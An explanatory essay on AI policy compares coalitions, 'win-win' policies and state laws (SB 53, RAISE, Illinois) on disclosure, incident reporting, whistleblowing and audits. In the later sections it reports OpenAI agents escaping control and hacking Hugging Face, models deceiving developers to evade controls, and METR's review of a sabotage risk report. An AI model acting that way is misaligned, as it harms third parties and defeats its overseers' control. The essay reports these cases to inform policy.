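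Two weeks later the Alliance for Secure AI signed a letter against the draft with the AI Now Institute, Data & Society and many unions and parents' groups. According to Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), the signatories thought that rules on using AI could not be neatly separated from rules on developing it. If a state forbids a model from explaining how to make a bioweapon, producing sexual images of children or refusing loans because of race, the developer has to comply by training the model differently. A ban on regulating development could therefore threaten all three prohibitions, so the signatories had a common interest even if they disagreed about which harm was worst.

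### When the coalition came apart

The coalition began to divide once the sponsors narrowed their bill. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the consumer group Public Knowledge among the draft's early critics. The FRONTIER Act then limited preemption to the catastrophic-risk rules it covered, leaving states free to legislate on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Public Knowledge switched to supporting it, according to Capitol Releases. ARI still wanted major changes, according to its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

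This split is almost the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The compromise protected the states' power to regulate present harms but took away some of their power to regulate catastrophic risk. In return, however, the bill would have created federal rules on catastrophic risk, while creating none on discrimination.

Which groups sign a letter also depends on its subject. On 16 September 2026 a coalition asked the Senate for binding safety standards, independent evaluations and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The letter, which ARI (2026) published, was mostly about catastrophic risk. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen signed it alongside the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. AI Now and Data & Society did not sign, but the organisers may never have asked them.

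Eight of the 20 organisations that signed the September letter had also signed the June one. All but the Alliance for Secure AI were consumer, good-government and technology-accountability groups, such as Common Cause, with no special attachment to either side of the academic dispute. Much of the cooperation in Washington seems to depend on these groups, just as a small share of papers supplies most of the links between the two research fields.

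Some individuals have moved further. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, complained in 2023 that people were using a "ghost story" about AI to hijack the debate over regulation. In March 2026, according to Dawn, she endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of 34 principles that the Future of Life Institute had helped to coordinate, as did Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon. The organisations behind it include the American Federation of Teachers and Pause AI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful systems. Endorsing principles is much easier than agreeing on a bill, but even a shared endorsement would have been hard to imagine in 2023.

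### Does talk of bias hurt safety in Washington?

Trump's words support part of Mowshowitz's claim. When he called for the ban in the defence bill, he complained that "DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in some states' AI models would undermine growth (Common Dreams, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, 2025). But his adviser David Sacks said the administration would not target state laws that protected children online (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

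Laws against AI discrimination did badly under this pressure. Colorado passed the country's best-known one in 2024, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). This was a serious loss for people who put present harms first, but the lawsuits explain it better than competition from AI safety advocates does.

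The association with bias does not seem to be the main obstacle, since a Republican's safety bill that avoided the subject still failed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, introduced the bill in 2026. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, including plans for protecting children who use chatbots, and to report incidents to the state. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill failed in the Senate.

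This is only one bill, but it suggests that the administration mainly objects to binding state rules, whichever risk they address. A few months later Trump ordered federal agencies to set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, so he was willing to act on their dangers.

After the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms, Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the bill itself. Lau, Frame and colleagues report that she also wants developers to disclose any use of AI to build new models with little human involvement, and to submit that use to audits. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.

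## Why might one policy reduce several risks at once?

Groups that rank AI risks differently have sometimes supported the same bill. Some writers think this could happen far more often, because a single policy can be a "win-win". That phrase can refer to three different claims:

- The policy reduces both present harms and catastrophic risk.
- The policy makes sense whichever forecast of AI progress turns out to be right.
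- The policy makes AI safer at little cost to innovation.

A policy can make sense on any forecast, or barely slow innovation, without reducing several risks at once. A ban on nonconsensual sexual deepfakes makes sense on any forecast, but it would do nothing to prevent an AI-designed pandemic. Voluntary security standards that help AI companies keep spies from stealing their models might slow innovation very little, but they wouldn't help a jobseeker whom biased software had turned down. People who disagree about which risk is worst need a policy that reduces several risks, because only that kind can protect each of them from the harm they fear most.

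### Policies that cover present and catastrophic harms

The Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement, argued in a one-page 2023 paper, *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, that several policies meant for present harms would also make advanced AI safer. The policies were legal liability for AI harms, closer regulation of how companies develop their models, and human oversight of automated decisions. The Center took the first two from a policy brief by the AI Now Institute, which prioritizes present harms, and the third from the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal.

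The argument has two premises: the same measure acts on something that contributes to both kinds of harm, and it does enough about each to be worth having. The center explained how each policy might work but didn't estimate how much it would achieve. For example, it thought rules on training data could reduce bias and stop companies from profiting from copyrighted work without paying for it, and might also help developers avoid badly specified objectives. The effect on bias is much easier to believe, because biased data is a known cause of biased decisions.

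The center also hoped that closer oversight of training data would slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research". Someone who wants safety with little harm to innovation would count that slowdown against the policy. The same rule could therefore be a win-win in the sense of reducing several risks at once, but not in the sense of serving both safety and innovation.

### Policies that make sense on rival forecasts

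*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, presents a joint list of policies from people with very different expectations of AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together. The paper grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

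They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the results would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this without changing their forecast, because they don't expect strong AGI that soon.

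All of them supported:

- research on aligning AI systems, along with safeguards that would still work if alignment failed;
- keeping current AI systems from controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, on their own;
- openness about safety measures, independent audits, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers;
- more technical expertise inside governments;
- the spread of AI products through the economy, partly because defenders can use them too;
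- watching for any company that uses AI to improve its AI rapidly in secret.

They described many such actions as "sensible in any possible future world". That is true only if each policy is useful whether progress is slow or fast. Openness about safety measures is probably useful in both cases, because it helps regulators find ordinary faults if progress is slow and gives them some warning if progress is fast.

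One side's forecasts have changed a great deal in the past year, which affects some policies on the list more than others. In the joint statement, everyone thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median was 2035. By November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues thought it about as likely as not that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. The argument for audits doesn't depend on the date, so this change doesn't affect it. But shorter timelines could weaken the argument for spreading AI products through the economy, which relied partly on people having time to learn about AI's weaknesses by using it.

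The list settles only part of the dispute over priorities. It came from people who disagreed about how fast AI would change the world, and it includes nothing on discrimination, fraud or privacy. Someone who puts present harms first could agree with every item and still think the most important policies were missing.

A no-regret policy meets a stricter test, because it must be worth having even if the risk that prompted it never appears. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting where Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu and outside experts discussed "no-regrets" actions against the misuse, proliferation and loss of control of advanced AI. Hiring AI experts into government could meet this test, because they could check the software a welfare office buys even if no AI system ever escaped human control.

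### Policies that cost innovation little

When Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, write about "win-win" policies, they mean ones that reduce risk without much effect on innovation. They work at LawAI, a legal research group, and their argument has four premises:

1. Transformative AI could really arrive within the next ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to govern it.
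3. A technology with major military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. The institutions needed for that oversight take years to build.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly improve their ability to regulate well later. That means collecting information from developers, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, helping companies protect their secrets, and hiring experts. They call this strategy "radical optionality" because it would keep more options open.

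They oppose adopting strict rules now because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. For instance, the United States passed a law on home taping in 1992, and personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete. But they reject leaving AI to the market, because a government that had done nothing to prepare might regulate harshly and incompetently once it saw a danger. They left wider emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them.

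The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital on it. They argue that even a 95% chance of wasting the money would be acceptable, given what is at stake. This is uncomfortably close to the reasoning behind Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough threat justifies any payment. It also leaves open how to set priorities, because even a government that can borrow more money has limited legislative time and a limited number of people who can test frontier models.

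Winter and Bullock admit that their policies would be mostly redundant if AI progress stalled and transformative AI was no longer expected. By that account, much of their programme is closer to insurance than to a no-regret policy, and taxpayers would pay most of the cost.

### Why different harms can have the same remedy

One policy can reduce several risks if they share a cause. Suppose a developer skips a month of testing to release a model before its rivals do. The tests might have shown that the model treats Black borrowers unfairly, or that it helps people make dangerous viruses. Either way, the developer gains from the early release and other people suffer most of the harm.

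*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes this as a gap between private and social returns. Moving fast earns a company customers, while the benefits of preparing for failures are spread across society, so companies prepare too little. If developers had to pay for the harm they caused, they would have more reason to look for both faults.

Several risks also share hidden information as a cause. Developers know much more about their models than anyone outside, so a regulator who can't see their test results may miss unfair lending as easily as a dangerous ability. But one remedy won't necessarily address every risk that shares a cause. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, by law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), gives the example of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This can reveal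 toxic outputs, how easily people can manipulate the model, and how much dangerous information it contains, but only if the testers look for all three. A specialist in lending discrimination wouldn't know which questions to ask about viruses. A law that gives outside testers access to models could help specialists in both fields, but someone would still have to pay for two sets of tests.

One agency can also oversee several risks. Tokson and colleagues argue that serious AI harms, present or future, require oversight at every major stage, from a model's design and training to changes made after its release. An agency that provided this oversight could use the same lawyers, computers and secure channels for several risks. This would cost less than setting up a separate agency for each, although inspectors would still have to decide what to inspect first.

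Tokson and colleagues add that early rules make later ones easier. Once a law on present harms exists, legislators can amend it to deal with new dangers instead of writing a new one. For example, if the law required the government to screen models for bias before release, officials could add a check for dangerous abilities.

Winter and Bullock are less optimistic about changing rules later. They point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They also discuss SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, changing the cost threshold would have required another bill.

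Both arguments can be right, because some parts of a law are easier to change than others. Adding a task to a working agency is easier than founding one during an emergency, but a number written into a statute can remain long after it stops making sense. Winter and Bullock would let an agency decide which models a law covers, since it could update the definition faster than a legislature. They accept that this gives more power to unelected officials. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that policymakers have the resources to act early and that they respond quickly as conditions change.

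### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

One driver may support a speed limit because it saves lives, and another because nobody has a right to endanger other people. Both can vote for the limit without settling who is right about ethics. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes do this, agreeing on a result and on narrow reasons for it without addressing their deeper principles.

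*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed the same approach for people who disagree about near-term and long-term AI risks. Stix and Maas think an incompletely theorized agreement fits when people are unlikely to resolve their underlying disagreement soon and share an urgent practical problem. The dispute over existential risk seems to meet the first condition, since well-informed forecasters still differ by decades. The urgency is more debatable, and Stix and Maas acknowledge that they assume AI policy is urgent and that others might disagree.

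Stix and Maas give the example of tools that influence people's behaviour without their knowledge. People who put present harms first might want to restrict these tools because companies use them to manipulate customers, while those concerned about the distant future might fear that a government could use more powerful versions to make its values permanent. Both groups could support a law that limits the tools and makes their operators accountable. Stix and Maas also suggest cooperation on military AI, disinformation, and norms for research that criminals could misuse.

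Such an agreement has to be about something specific. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreement on an abstract formula, such as "freedom of speech", from agreement on a particular practice. AI policy has plenty of abstract formulas. For example, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity needs a way of living with AI in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough stability between rival powers to build it. Few people would object to either goal, but a minister couldn't tell from them which bill to introduce.

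Stix and Maas use three historical cases to argue that experts have more influence when they cooperate:

- **Nanotechnology.** Researchers fell out publicly in the early 2000s, most famously in a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley over whether machines could build things molecule by molecule. The debate reduced a complicated field to a caricature with two sides. Stix and Maas think the researchers missed a chance to get politicians more involved in developing the technology responsibly.
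- **Recombinant DNA.** In the 1970s, biologists worried that combining DNA from different organisms might create new infectious diseases. They met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and set shared safety standards. Their openness encouraged public interest and gave policymakers a better basis for discussion.
- **Missile defence.** In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists joined forces against systems for shooting down ballistic missiles. They agreed on concrete goals, won over American officials and built links with Soviet scientists. Their work helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

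These cases support cooperation in general better than they support agreement without shared reasons. The missile-defence scientists shared both a goal and a theory of nuclear deterrence, so their agreement rested largely on shared reasons. Three selected cases also can't show how often united experts fail. A better precedent, which Stix and Maas mention only briefly, is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments adopted it in 1948 even though they had very different ideas about where rights come from.

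### When is a shared policy better than splitting the money?

People may agree on a policy that does too little good. In an invented example, a government can afford only one of three policies, or half of policy A and half of policy B. The table shows how many units of harm each choice would prevent, depending on which kind of risk is larger.

| Choice | If present harms dominate | If catastrophe dominates |
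|---|---|---|
| A, aimed at present harms | 10 | 1 |
| B, aimed at catastrophe | 1 | 10 |
| C, a shared policy | 7 | 7 |
| Half of A and half of B | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Let *p* be the probability that present harms dominate. The expected value of A is 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*. The expected value of B is 10 − 9*p*, while C is always worth 7. C is better than A if *p* is below two thirds, and better than B if *p* is above one third. People whose estimates fall between those figures should all choose C, even if they disagree about the exact value of *p*. Someone who puts *p* at 0.9 would expect 9.1 units from A and should prefer it.

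People who distrust all such probabilities can instead compare regret, the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved in the same circumstances. If catastrophe dominates, a government that chose A prevents 1 unit of harm when it could have prevented 10, so its regret is 9. The largest possible regret is also 9 for B, but only 3 for C and 4.5 for splitting the money.

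Now suppose that C is weaker and prevents only 4 units in each case. It still reduces both kinds of risk, but splitting the money would prevent 5.5 units whichever risk dominated. A shared policy therefore has to prevent more harm than a divided budget would, and reducing both risks doesn't guarantee that.

Splitting the money prevents 5.5 units only if half the money achieves half as much. If officials fund the best projects first, half the money might achieve 70% as much, and splitting it would prevent 7.7 units, more than even the stronger version of C would. If each policy needs an expensive laboratory before it can start, half the money might achieve only 30% as much. Splitting it would then prevent 3.3 units, and even the weaker version of C would prevent more.

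The stronger version of C can also appeal to people who would not choose it on their own. Someone who puts *p* at 0.9 values A at 9.1 units and B at only 1.9. If their side has an even chance of winning a political fight between A and B, the fight has an expected value of 5.5 units, so they would do better to accept C. They would need more than about a 71% chance of winning for the fight to be worthwhile. People with strong and opposite views therefore have a reason to sign an incompletely theorized agreement, as long as the shared policy is good enough and neither side is confident of winning.

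### How planners test a policy against many futures

Nobody has reliable numbers like these for real AI policies. Planners usually start with a forecast and choose the policy that suits it best. Mengesha warns that when the future is deeply uncertain, this approach can lead to gridlock, because people can't agree on the forecast, or to overconfidence in a plan that fails once events depart from the forecast.

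Robust decision-making, a set of methods that researchers at RAND developed around 2000, starts with the policies instead:

1. Analysts and officials agree on what they want to achieve and which policies to compare.
2. A computer simulates how each policy would perform in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures.
3. The analysts look for the conditions in which each policy fails.
4. Officials change the policy, or decide in advance what they will do if those conditions appear.

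They are looking for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. The stronger version of C in the invented example is robust in this sense.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes an early use of the method on climate policy. Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They used a search program to find 1,611 plausible futures to represent a far larger number, then focused on the five uncertain factors that mattered most to the decision. They measured each policy's regret in every future. They found that the combination could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology had large economies of scale or people could learn about it by adopting it.

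Before a legislature votes on a popular AI policy, the method could show how the policy might fail. The cost threshold in SB 1047 would have failed in any future where capable models became cheap to train. Analysts who included such futures could have warned the bill's drafters, who might then have chosen another definition or required a review once training costs fell below a certain level. People who disagree about how likely those futures are could still accept the warning.

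Winter and Bullock recommend similar flexibility through "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition is met. Mengesha also proposes that developers, cloud companies and governments file their planned responses to possible crises in a public authority's registry, to find gaps and conflicts in advance.

Robust methods still depend on judgement. Suppose AI progress is slow in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures. A policy that works only when progress is slow would succeed in 90% of them, but that figure reflects the analysts' choice of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether the method relies on hidden probabilities in this way, even though its supporters recommend it for cases where nobody can justify probabilities. They also ask why planners should settle for a good enough policy instead of seeking the best one after accounting for robustness. They noted in 2020 that the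 method was too new to have a suitable track record. It would probably be harder to use for AI than for carbon taxes, because economists have long records of how people respond to energy prices but nothing comparable for transformative AI.

### What do rival proposals all depend on?

Policymakers can also look for common ground by comparing existing proposals, without simulations. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compares five American proposals for governing AI. The proposals came from OpenAI; the AI Now Institute and two allied groups; a team of 24 scholars; the California legislature (SB 1047); and four US senators. The paper's first author is Mina Narayanan, not the Arvind Narayanan who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

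The CSET team asked what would have to be true for each proposal to work, and then counted how many proposals relied on the same assumption:

| Assumption | Proposals that share it |
|---|---|
| Disclosures from companies about AI development are useful | 5 of 5 |
| Developers, users and governments need to share information | 5 of 5 |
| Safety and risk-management standards are necessary | 5 of 5 |
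| Government has the skills for technical tasks such as setting standards | 4 of 5 |
| Independent auditors exist and have the capacity and access to do the work | 4 of 5 |
| Frameworks for reporting AI incidents are necessary | 3 of 5 |
| Watermarking AI output, or preventing model theft, is effective | 2 or 3 of 5 each |

The proposal from AI Now and its allies dealt mainly with consumers, civil rights and competition, while the other four focused on severe risks from the most advanced systems. But all five needed companies to disclose information. A government that hasn't decided between them could start with what most of them require. For example, technical staff hired now could later run a licensing system or enforce consumer law.

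The proposals agreed much less about which techniques work, so a government that relied on their common ground could collect a great deal of information and still not know how to make a model safe. Five hand-picked proposals from one country are also a small sample. The CSET team did not cover when to act, because the proposals rarely discussed the order in which governments should introduce their measures.

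An assumption shared by several proposals can still be wrong. Four of the proposals rely on independent auditors, but earlier research found that some auditors lack independence and that audit standards are often poorly defined. A government that adopted several proposals at once might also give the same auditors more work than they could handle. Narayanan and colleagues suggest dividing the work among more organisations, or giving new ones a reason to enter the field.

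## Do disclosure rules, audits and government expertise help with every kind of risk?

People outside an AI company can't act on a danger they don't know about, so proposals for governing AI often begin by asking for information. When Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, looked for policies that could satisfy both the ethics group and the safety group, they came up with six:

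- more AI expertise in government;
- better methods for measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are;
- audits by independent third parties;
- a public system for tracking AI incidents;
- disclosure by companies whose AI affects people's rights or safety;
- clear rules on who is liable for harm.

Liability makes companies pay for harm, while the other five policies mostly help outsiders find out what is happening. Whistleblower protection, which isn't on the list, would also help outsiders do this, and California and Illinois have since written it into law.

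Two groups can support "audits" or "transparency" and still want different rules. When Arnold and Toner wrote, no American state had a safety law for frontier AI developers. California, New York and Illinois now each have one, so we can check which harms the measures cover once legislators have drafted them.

### What would a company have to disclose?

If a law had made Epic publish the inputs to its sepsis tool, a hospital's statistician could have noticed that they included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The statistician could then have tested the tool on patients no doctor had treated yet. The hospital would have learned, before relying on the tool, that it missed most cases.

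Suppose a frontier developer publishes its tests of whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Outside biologists might notice that the tests covered textbook questions but not the laboratory problems that stop most amateurs. The developer could then run harder tests and add safeguards before release.

Both rules would count as transparency, but the hospital would learn nothing from the virus tests, and a list of Epic's inputs wouldn't help the biologists. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers only the virus tests. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's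 Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

SB 53 does make frontier developers publish each model's intended uses and any general restrictions on it, which might help an employer or hospital choose a product. But it doesn't require them to publish anything about bias. Arnold and Toner had suggested disclosing training data, internal test results and risk management practices for any AI that affects people's rights or safety. A law that broad could have covered both the sepsis tool and the virus tests, though a company would still have needed different documents for each.

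### Which harms do the laws cover?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a March 2026 amendment brought it closer to SB 53, partly by using revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. But New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

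The European Union's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter is the closest European equivalent to the two state laws.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | July 2025 |
| Computing used to train a covered model | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
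| Harm that counts | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Key definitions follow SB 53 | Includes one death, serious harm to health, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
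| Outside checks | Developer says how it uses third parties | Not required | Outside evaluators required, with exceptions |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This excludes most fraud, however large. Suppose criminals use cloned voices to steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 pensioners. They take $2 billion, twice the law's threshold, but in 200,000 separate incidents, all directed by people.

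SB 53 also excludes hiring discrimination, because a rejected applicant has lost no property and suffered no physical injury. Even if discriminatory AI cost billions of dollars a year, as one panellist in the Delphi study thought it might, the law would not cover those losses. Nor does it cover loss of privacy or nonconsensual sexual deepfakes.

The EU code goes further, because discrimination can breach fundamental rights and a developer might therefore have to report a serious case involving its model. The code also has a separate chapter on copyright. But its safety chapter lists only four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer could put far more effort into these than into bias and still follow the code.

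California mostly deals with present harms in other laws. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes two that Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, and SB 947 stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The state's rules therefore cover several kinds of harm, but few of them use the same mechanisms.

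### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack

Incident reporting could help with both fraud and loss of control. If banks reported every scam that used a cloned voice, an agency might notice criminals using the same script at a dozen banks and warn the rest. If a developer reported that an agent had escaped through a flaw in a common testing tool, the agency could tell other developers to fix the flaw before a more capable agent found it. One office could handle both kinds of report if its staff knew whom to warn. Arnold and Toner pointed out that aviation and cybersecurity already have public incident-tracking systems.

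SB 53's reporting system is much narrower. A developer generally has to report an incident only if it causes death, physical injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. That must be reported only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six months after SB 53 took effect. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the attack too minor to meet the law's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. A reporting system should record near misses like this one, because investigators can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. New York's 72-hour reporting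 deadline wouldn't help if New York also decided that such an attack was too minor to report.

OpenAI itself asked for a broader law in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes a September order in which Newsom asked the responsible state agency to consult experts and advise him by 16 November on extending incident reporting to loss-of-control events.

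The public doesn't yet know how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing yearly summaries in January 2027, without naming companies, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Even a count of zero would be weak evidence of safety, since the Hugging Face attack wouldn't have been counted.

Some figures have instead come out through a lawsuit that California filed on 16 November against OpenAI over the attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested these allegations, and not all of the 80 incidents were successful attacks. If the figures are right, about two-thirds of the incidents were missing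 from the public record.

### Who can safely blow the whistle?

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has left out of its reports, and they already understand the problem. An engineer at a hiring-software firm might learn that managers have hidden a test showing racial bias, and tell the state attorney general, who could demand the results. A safety tester at a frontier developer might learn that managers plan to release a model that failed its bioweapon tests, and tell someone with the power to investigate.

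Whistleblower protection is one of the better candidates for a shared policy because the same rule could protect both employees. A legislature could ban retaliation against anyone who reports that an AI system seriously endangers people or their rights. The government wouldn't need separate tests for bias and weapons before passing the law, but it would need people who could follow up the reports.

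SB 53's special whistleblower protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. One of those changes removed contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis.

These special protections would not cover the engineer who reported racial bias, but California already protects employees who report violations of the law, and racial discrimination in hiring is illegal. SB 53 adds the most protection for someone who reports a danger that no law yet forbids, but it protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not reports to journalists.

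The other two states differ from California on whistleblower protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* says that New York left it out of the final RAISE Act. Illinois will ban retaliation from 2028 and make large developers set up anonymous internal reporting channels, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

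### Why a bias audit can't find a dangerous capability

An auditor checking hiring software for bias might start by comparing how often it passes applicants from different groups. Suppose it passes 20% of white applicants and 12% of Black applicants. Black applicants then pass 60% as often, and American regulators have long treated a ratio below 80% as a rough warning sign. The auditor could then submit pairs of applications that differ only in a suspected proxy for race, such as a gap in employment, to see whether the proxy causes the difference. This audit requires statisticians, employment lawyers and the applicants' records.

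An auditor checking whether a model could help make a bioweapon needs different people and permissions. The public version may refuse to answer, so the auditor needs a version without safeguards to find out what information the model can provide. Biologists could give realistic planning tasks to people without training in biology, and compare those who had the model's help with those who didn't. The auditor also needs secure facilities, because the test results could be dangerous. To check for loss of control as well, the auditor would need the developer's internal records of what its AI agents had done.

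A single law could order both audits, but they would have very little work in common.

Rules about who may act as an auditor are much easier to share across different risks. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which will create a state registry of AI auditors. According to Mondaq's summary, auditors may not have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity, evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the past 12 months. These rules apply to audits of whether an AI system complies with state law, whatever harm the law covers. They address the earlier finding that some AI auditors lack independence.

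California does not generally require developers to hire these auditors, although having an audit may help them in court. Illinois will be the first state to require one. Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on 6 July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits start in January 2028, and developers must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving each one (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

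The weakness of the Illinois audits is that companies set much of the standard. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether a company followed its own framework. A company could therefore pass easily by promising very little, or fail by narrowly missing ambitious promises. The audits cover hiring bias only if the company chooses to include it in its framework.

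### Can governments share tests and experts?

Better measurement would make both audits more reliable. Arnold and Toner called current measurement methods rudimentary by the standards of other sciences and complained that companies could pick the results that made them look best. Red teams try whatever attacks occur to them, so two teams may reach different conclusions about the same model.

A standard bias test would let an employer compare two hiring products and buy the fairer one. A standard test of how often an agent could break into a copy of a company's network would let officials compare a new model with its predecessor and ask for more safeguards if the success rate had jumped. The two tests would have little in common but could be designed with similar methods. Epic's tool did well partly because a doctor's diagnosis had leaked into its data, and a language model can do well because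 its training data included the test questions. Researchers who learn how to keep such clues out of a test can help both hospitals and weapons experts.

Skilled public staff are easier to share across risks than tests are. New York is putting its RAISE Act office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. An engineer hired to read frontier developers' risk reports could also help the department's bank examiners assess a lending algorithm. The engineer would still need a biologist's help with biological weapons and a lawyer's help with discrimination, and could work on only one case at a time. New York will charge large developers to help pay for oversight, so the office may have a steadier budget than one that depends on the legislature for money.

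Keeping such people is harder, because the companies want them too. Arnold and Toner recommended higher public salaries and faster federal hiring. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, lists its contributors' later jobs. One moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another went to Anthropic, and an adviser went to OpenAI. Three people are too few to show a trend, but the agency and the companies it oversees are hiring from the same small group.

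### What did METR's reviews find?

Anthropic has let METR examine its risk reports several times, which gives some evidence of what outside review can achieve. In March 2026 METR reviewed an unredacted version of the company's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match a revised draft. In May METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

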